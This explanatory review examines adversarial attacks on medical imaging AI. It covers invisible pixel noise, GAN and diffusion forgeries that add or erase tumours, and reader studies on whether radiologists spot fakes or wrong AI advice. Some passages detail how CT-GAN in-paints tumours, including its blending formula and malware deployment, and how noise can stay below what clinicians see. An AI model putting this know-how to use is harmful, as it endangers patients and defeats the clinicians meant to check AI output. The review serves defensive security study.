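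Whether a defence is worth the accuracy it gives up depends heavily on how often attacks occur where the model is used, and nobody knows the true rates. If one scan in 100,000 at a hospital were an attack, and all errors were equally harmful, giving up even a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy would do more harm than good. If one photograph in 20 sent to an insurer were altered, the insurer could accept a loss of 4.75 points.

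Raff and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest kind to carry out if a company improves only its standard security and the accuracy of its models. How soon that might happen in medical billing depends on how much money and effort other kinds of fraud take.

### The disease is still there to see

Adversarial noise changes how the software reads an image but not what a clinician sees in it. Suppose noise makes a model call a chest X-ray normal when the patient has a collapsed lung. The edge of the lung is still visible, so a radiologist who looks for it will see that the model is wrong. Making the noise fainter does not help the attacker here, because it leaves that edge even clearer.

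Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that noise is less worrying than changes to the visible anatomy. An expert may easily catch a noise attack because the wrong output does not match what the image shows, and radiologists review images every day anyway. Their experiment used images with altered anatomy, so it did not test this claim. Experiments on how doctors read images with AI could show whether they overrule a confident output.

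Even if they always did, that would protect only patients whose images an expert reads in time. Autonomous readers and filters eliminate the expert's reading, and a misled triage program delays it. A hospital could have an expert check every image, but the software would then save much less labour than intended.

The argument is also weaker for the borderline cases that a careful fraudster would choose, because an expert may not have a firm enough opinion to dispute the model's output.

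A radiologist who catches a model's wrong answer may also not realise that an attack caused it. If they take it for an ordinary error, they will probably correct the report and move on, which protects the patient but leaves the attacker free to try again. To recognise the attack, someone would have to collect cases where radiologists disagreed with the model and notice that they were too frequent or followed a pattern.

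### Attack or workaround

Slee (2019) wrote *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* in response to the *Science* article by Finlayson and colleagues. He compares an adversarial example with a workaround, which is an input that someone designs to make a model correct a mistake. Workarounds are common wherever software has taken over decisions. In Ontario, for example, welfare caseworkers whose job had become entering data into a scoring system learned to enter it in ways that brought the decisions closer to what they thought clients needed and the law allowed.

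By definition, an adversarial example makes the model's answer for the altered image, f(x + δ), differ from the correct label y. In a workaround, the model's answer for the original image is wrong and its answer for the altered image equals y. Suppose an insurer's model classifies a mole as benign, and the dermatologist adds noise that changes the classification to malignant. This is an adversarial example if the mole is benign and a workaround if it is a melanoma. The photograph, noise and model are identical in both cases, so nobody can use the definition to tell them apart without knowing y.

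Some definitions also require that the attacker intend the model to make a mistake, but Slee replies that machine learning has no way to represent intent. Defining an attack as any deliberate attempt to influence a model would not help either, because anyone who polishes a résumé would then count as an attacker.

Slee concludes that the label is biased, because treating billing as a security problem with the doctor as the likely attacker means adopting the point of view of the insurer or of the company that sells it the software. His main practical concern is the *Science* article's recommendation to store a hash of each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if the file is altered. Slee accepts that hashes would deter fraud, but objects that they would also prevent workarounds and leave doctors with less room for judgment.

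The charge of taking sides is only partly fair. Slee himself notes that the *Science* article mentions the insurers' interest in paying less. The 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues describes an insurer as the attacker. In their example, government guidelines require the insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy, and the insurer adds noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify. A hash made by the camera would expose the insurer's change as readily as a doctor's.

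The correct diagnosis can also sometimes be established later, because a pathologist can examine a mole under a microscope after a surgeon removes it. One result is weak evidence of the doctor's honesty, since honest and dishonest doctors can each be right or wrong about a single mole. But over several hundred moles, a doctor who was correcting the model's mistakes should have found many more melanomas than one who was inventing reasons to operate. This check works only when the patient has the operation, so it can't help patients whom an insurer has wrongly refused.

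Fraud investigators routinely assess intent, even if it may be outside machine learning, and concealment is one of the things they look for. A doctor who thinks the model is wrong can send the original photograph with a note explaining why, whereas adding invisible noise hides the disagreement from the insurer. Disclosure is therefore a workable way to tell an honest correction from fraud, even when the mole itself is ambiguous.

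The test is fair only if the insurer reads the note. Slee quotes an article on doctors and reimbursement reporting a suspicion that some insurers routinely refuse claims they would approve on appeal, knowing that many doctors won't have time to appeal. If insurers don't read objections, an honest doctor may have the same reason to hide the change as a dishonest one.

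## The view that altered and fabricated scans are the greater danger

A radiologist can overrule a model misled by noise, but may not be able to do so if the attacker changes the anatomy shown in the scan. Adding a tumour to a CT scan, or erasing one, gives the radiologist and the software the same false evidence, so neither can correct the other. Zhou and colleagues regard this as the more challenging attack for that reason. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) had already tested it in *CT-GAN* on three radiologists and a lung cancer model, with almost complete success.

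Altering a scan's content is a kind of forgery, and it would work even in a hospital with no diagnostic AI. The forger doesn't need the target model's gradient or a surrogate model, and Mirsky and colleagues trained their system without using the model it later deceived. AI matters mainly because it has made realistic forgeries quick and cheap to produce.

### How a generative model fills in part of a scan

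Forgers could always cut a tumour out of one scan and paste it into another, but the result tends to look wrong. Tumours are often attached to airways or lung walls, each scanner leaves its own noise pattern, and the hundreds of slices in a CT scan must be consistent with one another. When Mirsky and colleagues used a program to paste real tumours into ten healthy scans, a radiologist who knew that some scans were fake identified all ten, but also wrongly judged three of ten authentic scans to be fake.

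In-painting avoids this by generating new tissue to fit its surroundings. Mirsky and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. "Adversarial" here refers to that contest, not to adversarial examples. During training, a program cuts a small cube around a tumour out of a real scan and blanks the centre. One network, the generator, fills in the blank. The other, the discriminator, receives the cube with either the original or the generated centre and estimates which it is. Training repeatedly adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them.

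A generator trained only on tumours 10 to 16 mm across will fill any blank with a tumour of about that size. To remove tumours, the team trained a second generator on cubes containing only harmless nodules less than 3 mm across, so it fills the blank with healthy-looking lung.

To alter a scan, the program picks a location, cuts out a cube and rescales it to 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side. It blanks the central 16 × 16 × 16 voxels for the generator to fill. It then restores the original scale, adds grain to hide the blur that rescaling causes, and puts the cube back. For an added tumour, each voxel v in the final scan is a blend of the generated value and the original one:

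v = W · v(new) + (1 − W) · v(old)

The weight W ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher where the new tissue is denser, but it falls towards the edges of the cube. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. At the centre of the cube, the team's settings make W about 0.01 for air-filled lung at −800 and more than 0.99 for soft tissue at 0. The tumour therefore goes in almost unchanged, while the lung around it keeps its original texture.

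One such cube is about 0.02% of a lung scan, which can have more than 157 million voxels. Each generator took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card, using scans from a free public collection. Altering a scan takes milliseconds. The team designed the process to run unattended as malware, and also intercepted scans inside a working hospital with the hospital's permission.

Generators have improved since then. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, and it fills a gap by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step to match the surroundings. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Santos, 2026) reviews 60 studies and describes these models as the state of the art. The studies have legitimate aims, but one common use, replacing diseased tissue with a healthy-looking version, is technically the same operation as erasing a tumour.

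Forgers also no longer have to train a model. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) made 60,000 forgeries from real chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. They used ten image editors that follow written instructions, including general-purpose products from Google and OpenAI. Half the forgeries add signs of disease and the other half remove them. Google's Gemini wrote each instruction, checked a trial edit for anatomical mistakes, and revised the instruction until the result passed.

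Bortsova and colleagues left content alteration out of their 2020 study because it was hard to do well, but it is much easier now. The collection of edited images is better evidence of how easy forgeries are to produce than of how many would deceive a clinician, because Gemini was used instead of a radiologist to decide which edits were good enough.

### Readers who suspect nothing

Mirsky and colleagues gave 100 lung CT scans, 70 of them altered, to three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. In the first of two trials, the radiologists diagnosed 80 of the scans without knowing what the experiment was about. Ten of these scans showed real cancer and ten were healthy. The researchers had added tumours to another 30 and removed tumours from the remaining 30.

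The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy, although the individual results in the paper put the second figure at 90% (81 of 90 readings). The same radiologists made only one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. They thought that all the added tumours needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

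Three quarters of the scans in this trial were forged, but when the researchers asked afterwards, only one radiologist reported anything abnormal, and that was some noise where a tumour had been.

The AI that read the same scans had won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017. Mirsky and colleagues report that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, but their table shows that it still found cancer in four of the 30 scans with tumours removed. By either count, it did no better than the radiologists.

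Zhou and colleagues had less success against a mammography model they had built themselves. Their GAN redrew the whole mammogram instead of a cut-out region. The model had classified 363 original images correctly but misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69%). Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, but adding it worked in only 209 of 319. This may be partly because the model tended to classify images as healthy, as it had already missed 30 of 74 real cancers.

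A later and larger study used fabricated images instead of altered ones. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (*Radiology*, March 2026), Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of 154 X-rays and diagnosed each one, without knowing that ChatGPT had generated 77 of them. When asked afterward whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% of the radiologists said some of the images were AI-generated.

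The 41% figure is the share of radiologists, seven of 17, who noticed that the set contained fakes, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. They did not have to pick out each fake. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, says that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which could easily be mistaken for a detection rate per image. The other ten radiologists went through 77 fakes without reporting any. One reason may be that they did not know such images were possible. According to Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, 76% of the participants had been unaware that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

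### Readers who look for forgeries

In their second trial, Mirsky and colleagues told the same radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the fake and removed tumours in 20 more scans. The researchers had altered only ten of these scans, adding tumours to five and removing them from the other five. The added tumours still deceived the radiologists in 9 of 15 readings (60%), and the removals in 13 of 15 (87%).

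The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few readings. But it makes sense that a warning helps more against added tumours than against removed ones, since a radiologist can examine a suspicious nodule closely, while a removal leaves nothing in particular to examine. One radiologist also learned to recognise a pattern that showed several of the added tumours were fake.

That radiologist later caught all ten of the crudely pasted tumours. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which they say succeeds "nearly every time", but that success rate comes from radiologists who had no warning. The 60% from the warned trial is the fairer comparison. In-painting still does much better than pasting, though by less than the researchers suggest.

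After Tordjman and colleagues told their 17 radiologists about the fakes, the radiologists sorted the ChatGPT set into real and generated images with a mean accuracy of 75%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. Guessing would give 50%. On another 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a specialised generator from Stanford, accuracy was 70%. Radiologists with more experience were no more accurate, but specialists in bones and joints were. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines, symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures.

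Some of those flaws disappear when the generator starts from a real X-ray. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this with newer image models from OpenAI and Google. They took 320 real X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia, and turned each radiology report into a written instruction. Each model made two fakes per case, one from the instruction alone and one from the instruction plus a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists, who did not know how many of the 1,600 images were fake, judged them one at a time.

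The radiologists identified 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. They mistook 7.6% of the real images for fakes. Their agreement about which of the images based on real X-rays were fake was only slightly better than chance. Fake images of a collapsed lung were the easiest to recognise, perhaps because the models drew the fine line at the lung's edge poorly.

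Other kinds of image seem about as hard to judge, although the evidence is thin. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025), one radiologist judged ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray images, half of them generated, with 72.3% accuracy. A pathologist scored 74.1% on tissue slides and a gastroenterologist 68.5% on endoscopy images. All the images were 256 × 256 pixels, far smaller than those specialists normally see.

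#### Whether training helps

Zhou and colleagues tried to teach five breast radiologists to recognise altered mammograms. The radiologists first judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two side by side, with no further explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images.

| Experience in breast imaging | Fakes identified, before | Fakes identified, after | Real images accepted, before | Real images accepted, after |
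|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. After training, they identified 49% of the fakes on average, up from 46%, but accepted 78% of the real images, down from 83%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no loss of accuracy on real images. The table supports this for only one of them, the radiologist with 12 years of experience. The one with 13 years caught more fakes but also rejected more real images, which suggests that this reader had become more suspicious rather than better at telling them apart. A course that explained what to look for might work better than unexplained examples.

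### How far the results carry over to a hospital

The test conditions differed from ordinary hospital work, and from one another.

| Trial | Radiologists | Share of images altered or generated | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues, before warning | 3 | 75% | Disease |
| Mirsky and colleagues, after warning | 3 | 50% | Which tumours were real, fake or removed |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | 50% | Authenticity |
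| Tordjman and colleagues, before warning | 17 | 50% | Image quality and disease |
| Tordjman and colleagues, after warning | 17 | 50% | Authenticity |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 80% | Authenticity |

The study tested only three radiologists. Mirsky and colleagues argue that the three agreed so closely that more readers would probably not have changed the results. But agreement among three people is weak evidence about radiologists in general, and in the other studies the ability to recognise fakes varied widely between readers. Still, added tumours deceived the unsuspecting radiologists in 89 of 90 readings, and that result would be misleading only if these three were very unusual. The figures from the trial in which the radiologists were warned are much less reliable.

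Reduced resolution is a problem mainly for the mammogram study. Zhou and colleagues shrank images of up to 4,096 × 3,328 pixels to 1,728 × 1,408, leaving less than a fifth of the pixels in the largest ones. Shrinking may hide traces of the forgery, but it can also make genuine images look strange. In a preliminary session in which every mammogram was real, three of the five radiologists accepted only 53% to 60% of them as genuine. When two radiologists judged even smaller versions, one caught more fakes than before and the other caught fewer, so it is hard to say whether full-size images would have raised or lowered the scores. The objection does not apply to the CT experiment, in which radiologists read complete scans and spent about ten minutes on each.

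Zhou and colleagues also asked radiologists only whether an image was real, not whether the patient had cancer. A radiologist might believe an altered mammogram was real but still see that the added lump looked harmless, so the attack would fail. Wang and colleagues likewise did not check whether their fakes showed the disease convincingly, and they told the radiologists which finding each image was meant to show. The first trial by Mirsky and colleagues is therefore the best evidence that forgery leads to wrong diagnoses. It covers one disease, and the forgeries added or removed small nodules, not large tumours or cancers that had spread.

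Fakes would be far rarer in practice than in any of these tests, so a radiologist's suspicion would be less useful. If 100 of every 100,000 chest X-rays were fakes based on real ones, a radiologist would flag 34 of the fakes and about 7,600 genuine X-rays at the rates Wang and colleagues measured. Fewer than one flagged image in 200 would be a fake. Radiologists would probably respond by flagging fewer images, and so miss more fakes.

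The lack of patient histories and earlier scans may have made the fakes harder to detect than they would be in a hospital. None of the four studies describes giving the radiologists earlier images of the same patient, which hospitals often have. Zhou and colleagues expect a wholly fabricated image to stand out against a patient's previous scans and diagnoses. An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives indirect evidence that comparison helps. They put each missed fake based on a real X-ray beside a genuine X-ray showing the same disease, and radiologists picked out the fake 79% of the time when OpenAI's model had made it and 84% when Google's had. But the radiologists knew that exactly one of the two was fake, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the genuine X-ray came from a different person.

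Earlier scans would expose some forgeries more easily than others. If an attacker erases a tumour that doctors already know about, the previous scan still shows it, and a cancer that vanishes without treatment should prompt questions. A patient at a first screening has no earlier scan to compare. An added tumour is easier to reconcile with a clean earlier scan, since cancers do appear between scans. The follow-up scan is riskier for the attacker, who would have to alter it too. Mirsky and colleagues found that their generator could make the tumour appear to grow, but the attacker would need continued access to the patient's images. A biopsy would probably also expose the forgery, but only after the patient had undergone it.

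### What the reader studies imply about invisible noise

None of these studies tested faint noise. When Mirsky's radiologists saw cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours, they were correctly describing what the scans showed. That result is not evidence that a radiologist would accept a model's wrong answer about an accurate scan. The difficulty of spotting a generated X-ray also does not show that clinicians would miss adversarial noise, because the clues are different. A generated image may have bones that are too smooth, while adversarial noise adds a faint texture over the patient's real bones.

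The studies do weaken the more general claim that a human reader makes tampering with medical images harmless. The reader protects against tampering only if the image they see still contains the evidence of disease. A tumour painted into a scan before the scan reaches the PACS can deceive everyone who opens the file, which adversarial noise can't do. If the altered copy goes only to the AI software, a painted tumour has little advantage over noise.

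Altering an image's content could also let fraudsters do without adversarial noise. Finlayson and colleagues expected them to need it once insurers checked whose body a picture showed, but a photograph of the patient's own mole, edited to add signs of cancer, might pass that check. It might also satisfy an auditor, because the mole would look malignant. Wang and colleagues warn that people could now alter a normal X-ray of their own chest to show signs of illness.

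It is uncertain whether such an image would pass an automated identity check, because the models that Wang and colleagues used also altered the rest of the X-ray. On a scale where 1 means identical, the fakes' average structural similarity to the originals was 0.68 for OpenAI's model and 0.61 for Google's. Methods that alter only a cut-out region preserve far more of the patient's anatomy.

Faint noise still has one advantage for a dishonest doctor, which is that the photograph will match the mole if an investigator examines the patient. The doctor can then blame the software for the wrong classification. A doctor who submitted a picture of a cancer the patient does not have would find the mismatch much harder to explain.

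## Whether small pixel changes are invisible to clinicians

Faint noise helps a dishonest doctor only if the people who open the file can't see it. Researchers who call their noise imperceptible usually cite a small perturbation limit or a high similarity score between the altered image and the original. Neither requires anyone to view the image on the screen and with the settings a clinician would use.

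### How the display changes the noise

A CT scanner typically stores each pixel as one of 4,096 values, from about −1,024 to 3,071 Hounsfield units (HU). The eye can't separate that many shades of grey, so radiologists choose a window, the range of densities that the viewer spreads from black to white. Everything below the window appears black and everything above it white. On a screen with grey levels from 0 to 255, a change of Δ units in the file appears as:

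displayed change = 255 × Δ / window width

An epsilon of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 is 41 HU if the scale covers the full range of values the scanner can store. The same 41 HU change looks very different across typical window settings.

| View | Window width (HU) | Displayed change (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stored range | 4,096 | 2.5 |
| Lung | 1,500 | 7 |
| Soft tissue | 400 | 26 |
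| Brain | 80 | 131 |

FGSM raises some pixel values and lowers neighbouring ones, so two adjacent pixels of the same tissue can end up 82 HU apart, which is more than the width of the brain window. Noise that was barely visible across the full range would look like static on a brain scan shown in that window, and a radiologist would notice it without seeing the original.

Many developers, however, apply a window before the network receives the image. If the network's scale covers only the 80 HU of the brain window, an epsilon of 0.02 is 0.8 HU, or 2.5 grey levels in that window. Ordinary brain scans have noise of a few HU, which would probably hide the change. The same epsilon can therefore be obvious or invisible depending on how the software prepares the image.

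Whether a change is visible also depends on the screen. When an 8-bit screen displays the full range of a 12-bit scan, 16 neighbouring stored values share each shade of grey, so a change of a few units may not show until someone narrows the window. Diagnostic monitors are brighter than office ones, often show 1,024 shades or more, and are calibrated so that equal steps look about equally distinct in dark and bright areas. An insurance auditor using an ordinary laptop could therefore miss noise that a radiologist would see.

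Noise is easiest to see where the image is smooth, such as in the dark air around a patient's body. It is harder to see on a stained tissue slide, where the colour changes sharply every few pixels. Zooming in helps clinicians see the noise because it enlarges it. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, note that radiologists must often zoom in a long way to see microcalcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of breast cancer.

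*IAP* (2025) describes an attack that chooses where to place a patch and how to colour it so that people are unlikely to notice it. In a test on non-medical images, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered pictures with the originals. They picked out the altered picture 4.2% of the time when it was made with this method and 94.5% of the time when it was made with an older one.

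### What a similarity score measures

The most common similarity score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004. It compares two images, x and y, one small patch at a time:

SSIM = [ (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) ] / [ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) ]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance (how much the brightness varies within the patch), and σₓᵧ is the covariance (how closely the two patches vary together). The constants C₁ and C₂, usually the squares of 1% and 3% of the brightness range, prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical patches score 1, and the image's score is the average over all patches.

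Suppose an attacker adds noise of plus or minus 1% of the range, which an epsilon of 0.02 allows on a scale from −1 to 1. In a perfectly smooth patch, the average brightness hardly changes and the original has no variation to preserve, so the SSIM formula reduces to C₂ / (C₂ + noise²), or 0.0009 / 0.0010, giving a score of 0.90. In a textured patch whose brightness has a standard deviation of 8% of the range, the same noise gives 0.99. Unlike epsilon, SSIM accounts for texture hiding noise.

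The SSIM score depends on the display window as well as the noise. In the soft-tissue window, noise of 41 HU is about 10% of the displayed range, and the smooth patch scores 0.08. It scores 0.90 when a researcher computes SSIM on the full-range file, although a radiologist may never look at the scan that way.

Averaging can also hide a change confined to a small area. The cube that Mirsky and colleagues replaced to add or remove a tumour was about 0.02% of a lung scan, so even if every patch in the cube scored 0, the average for the scan would be 0.9998. Conversely, moving a finely textured image sideways by a pixel or two, a shift that nobody would notice, can lower its score sharply.

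For these reasons, no particular score marks the point at which a change becomes invisible. Bortsova and colleagues write that no accepted threshold exists for SSIM or any similar measure, and that researchers would have to find one and check it against human vision. *VSF-Med* (2025), a framework for testing medical AI models that handle both images and text, nevertheless requires an SSIM of 0.85 or less "to ensure human imperceptibility". A higher score means a closer match, so the rule as written excludes the images closest to the originals and admits badly damaged ones. The intended rule may be 0.85 or more, but that threshold would also be arbitrary. The alterations it covers include checkerboard overlays and random arrows, which a clinician would almost certainly notice if they were strong enough to matter.

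*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes an attack that redraws the X-ray with an image generator instead of adding noise. The altered images had a structural similarity (SSIM) score of 0.908. Clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a test with one disease, but for only 73.8% in a test with many. Some of the difference may be ordinary inconsistency between readings. Still, the fairly high similarity score did not guarantee that an image kept its medical meaning, and the paper warns that such scores can't establish this.

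### What people have seen

Bortsova and colleagues tested six perturbation limits, from 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. The lead authors compared a sample of altered images with the originals and judged how subtle the noise was. They could faintly see it in chest X-rays at 0.02, but noticed it in retinal photographs and tissue images only at higher limits. They suggest that differences in colour, evenness, contrast and resolution may explain this. They used 0.02 for the rest of their experiments because it was the highest limit at which the noise still looked subtle in all three kinds of image.

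They also computed structural similarity (SSIM) for every image. Images altered by the one-step FGSM attack scored lower than those altered by the repeated-step PGD attack at the same epsilon. PGD can change many pixels by less than epsilon, so two attacks with the same epsilon may not be equally visible.

It is unclear whether these observers saw more or less than a clinician would. They had the original for comparison and knew which image was altered, which makes noise easier to spot. But they were imaging researchers judging their own attack, and their chest X-rays measured only 256 × 256 pixels, a small fraction of the resolution a radiologist normally sees. Bortsova and colleagues said the best test would be a blinded study with medical experts.

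Searches up to December 2026 found no study that tested whether a group of radiologists could see pixel noise. Zhou and colleagues tested breast radiologists, but on mammograms that a generator had redrawn, and redrawing leaves different clues from pixel noise. In each of two pathology studies, only one doctor looked at the altered images.

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, came closer to measuring visibility. They took three image tiles from kidney cancer slides and attacked each with PGD at 50 strengths, from 0 to 0.5. A medical doctor who did not know the strengths sorted the tiles into those with and without detectable noise. They estimated from the doctor's answers a detection threshold of 0.19 for noise computed on a ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on a vision transformer.

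Far weaker attacks degraded the ResNet's performance. At an epsilon of 0.0015, less than a hundredth of the detection threshold, its AUC for telling apart types of kidney cancer fell from 0.960 to 0.429. For types of stomach cancer, it fell from 0.782 to 0.000. One doctor and three tiles are too few to establish the threshold, but the gap is so wide that a few more observers would probably not have closed it.

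However, the paper does not state the intensity scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a grey level in an 8-bit image, and on a scale from −1 to 1 it is half that. Slide images normally use 8 bits per colour and store only whole levels, so saving the altered image would round the noise away. The attack would be invisible, but only someone who could feed fractional values directly to the network could use it.

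The detection threshold of 0.19 also looks high. On a scale from 0 to 1, it equals about 48 grey levels out of 255. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, limited their noise to 20, presumably on the same 255-level scale. They call it visually imperceptible, but also report that the same pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" on a second collection of tissue images. One possible explanation for the higher threshold is that PGD used only part of the change it was allowed in the kidney cancer test, so the doctor never saw noise of 48 levels.

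The example from Wang and Yang's team also shows that a pathologist may see a perturbation without recognising it as one. Their noise often contains small dark structures that resemble scattered cell nuclei. A pathologist might mistake these for part of the tissue or a staining flaw.

Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, avoided the rounding problem. They had full access to the breast tumour classifier they attacked, and every attack succeeded even when each pixel could change by only one grey level in 256, the smallest change that a file can store. This is close to the smallest change that an ordinary screen can display, and a pathologist would be very unlikely to see it on textured tissue.

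The researchers' test with a pathologist does not directly prove that the noise is invisible. They chose 20 image patches containing tumour, added noise that made the model classify them as healthy, and asked the pathologist to label the original and altered versions in two rounds. The pathologist found tumour in 17 and 18 of the originals, and in 18 of the altered versions both times. The noise therefore did not affect the diagnosis, but the researchers did not ask whether the pathologist could see it, and a person can notice grain all over a slide and still recognise a tumour.

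Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, make the same confusion in their definition of imperceptible noise. Their model detects faint objects in CT images of a plastic test block. They count noise as imperceptible if a human observer would still give the same answer about whether an object is present and where. By that standard, noise that anyone could see would be imperceptible as long as it did not change that answer. The difference between seeing noise and being misled by it matters for fraud, because an auditor who sees strange grain in an image may investigate a claim even if the diagnosis looks right.

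Newer studies have begun to collect clinicians' ratings, but they don't measure visibility separately. In *When Background Matters* (2026), three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated attacks on AI models that describe medical images. Their overall score runs from 1 to 5, and the top mark requires both an imperceptible change and clinically harmful text, so a middling score could mean that the noise was visible or that the text was not very harmful.

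A survey on bird photographs in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a design that would suit medicine better. Participants first saw one clean and one heavily altered example, then judged 50 pictures one at a time. These were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and altered by up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels out of 255. Including the originals allows false alarms to be counted, and the graded limits show roughly where detection begins. A medical version would also need to let radiologists zoom and change the window on full-size scans.

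### Why networks react to changes this small

Attacks on medical models may need less noise than attacks on models of everyday photographs. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of moles, with full access to each model. With the change to each pixel limited to 1/255, the PGD attack reduced accuracy from 91%, 94% and 88% to less than 0.5% on all three. That limit is one grey level in an 8-bit image, or half a level if they applied it after rescaling the images to run from −1 to 1. They say attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255.

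The comparison exaggerates the difference because the figure for everyday photographs comes from targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong answer out of many. The medical attacks could succeed with any wrong answer, and each of these three tests had only one possible wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness. The first is that some medical images have complex biological texture over large areas, and the network's output is sensitive to small changes throughout those areas. The second, which they give more weight, is that developers use networks too large for the task. ResNet-50, which was designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories, has far more capacity than it needs to separate two kinds of X-ray. When they plotted the loss around individual medical images, it rose very steeply with small changes to the image, while around everyday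 photographs it was nearly flat.

One of their results doesn't fit the second explanation well. Chest X-ray models with three or four possible answers were easier to fool than the model with two, although a harder task should make better use of a large network. Those models were also less accurate on clean images, so they may have been easier to fool because they had less margin for error.

The same paper states that medical adversarial examples are "easily detected" by programs that examine the network's internal values. This result doesn't show whether people can see the changes.

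An attacker with full access to the target model can therefore keep the noise well below the level a clinician is likely to see. An attacker who must rely on a surrogate model has a smaller margin. When Bortsova and colleagues tested attacks without access to the target, the noise became visible before the attack reached its full effect.

Makino and colleagues provide evidence that networks use fine detail that radiologists don't need. They tested ten radiologists and several networks on the same 720 mammography examinations, using nine levels of blur, including none. Each radiologist saw each examination once, at a randomly chosen level. For soft-tissue lesions such as masses, blurring made the networks worse at separating cancer from healthy tissue but had almost no effect on the radiologists. For microcalcifications, it made both worse, so the study could not show that they relied on different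 features for these.

In a second experiment, seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious areas in each image from 120 examinations. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those areas harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail that affected the networks was therefore in places the radiologists did not consider suspicious, where noise might also attract less attention.

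This is indirect evidence about adversarial noise, because blurring removes fine detail while an attack adds it. The soft-tissue results are also based on only 30 cancers. When the researchers trained networks on blurred images, most of the effect on soft-tissue lesions disappeared, so networks can learn to do without fine detail even if they normally use it.

The experiment also suggests that radiologists can see a change without being misled by it. Earlier research had found that radiologists can see blur equivalent to 0.4 mm of movement, and Makino and colleagues used blur of up to 4 mm. The radiologists could presumably see that many of the images were blurred, yet they judged the soft-tissue lesions about as well as before.

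## Whether a clinician would notice the wrong answer

Clinicians who can't see the noise in an image may still notice that the AI's answer is wrong, as Zhou and colleagues expected. This assumes that a clinician who can see the evidence of disease will trust it over an AI answer given with high confidence.

People often don't notice when an automated system gives a wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

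Experiments in which radiologists receive wrong AI advice about unaltered images are a fair substitute for testing a noise attack. If the noise is invisible, the radiologist sees an accurate scan with a false answer beside it in both cases.

### Planted errors

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, which was fictitious. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists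 and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

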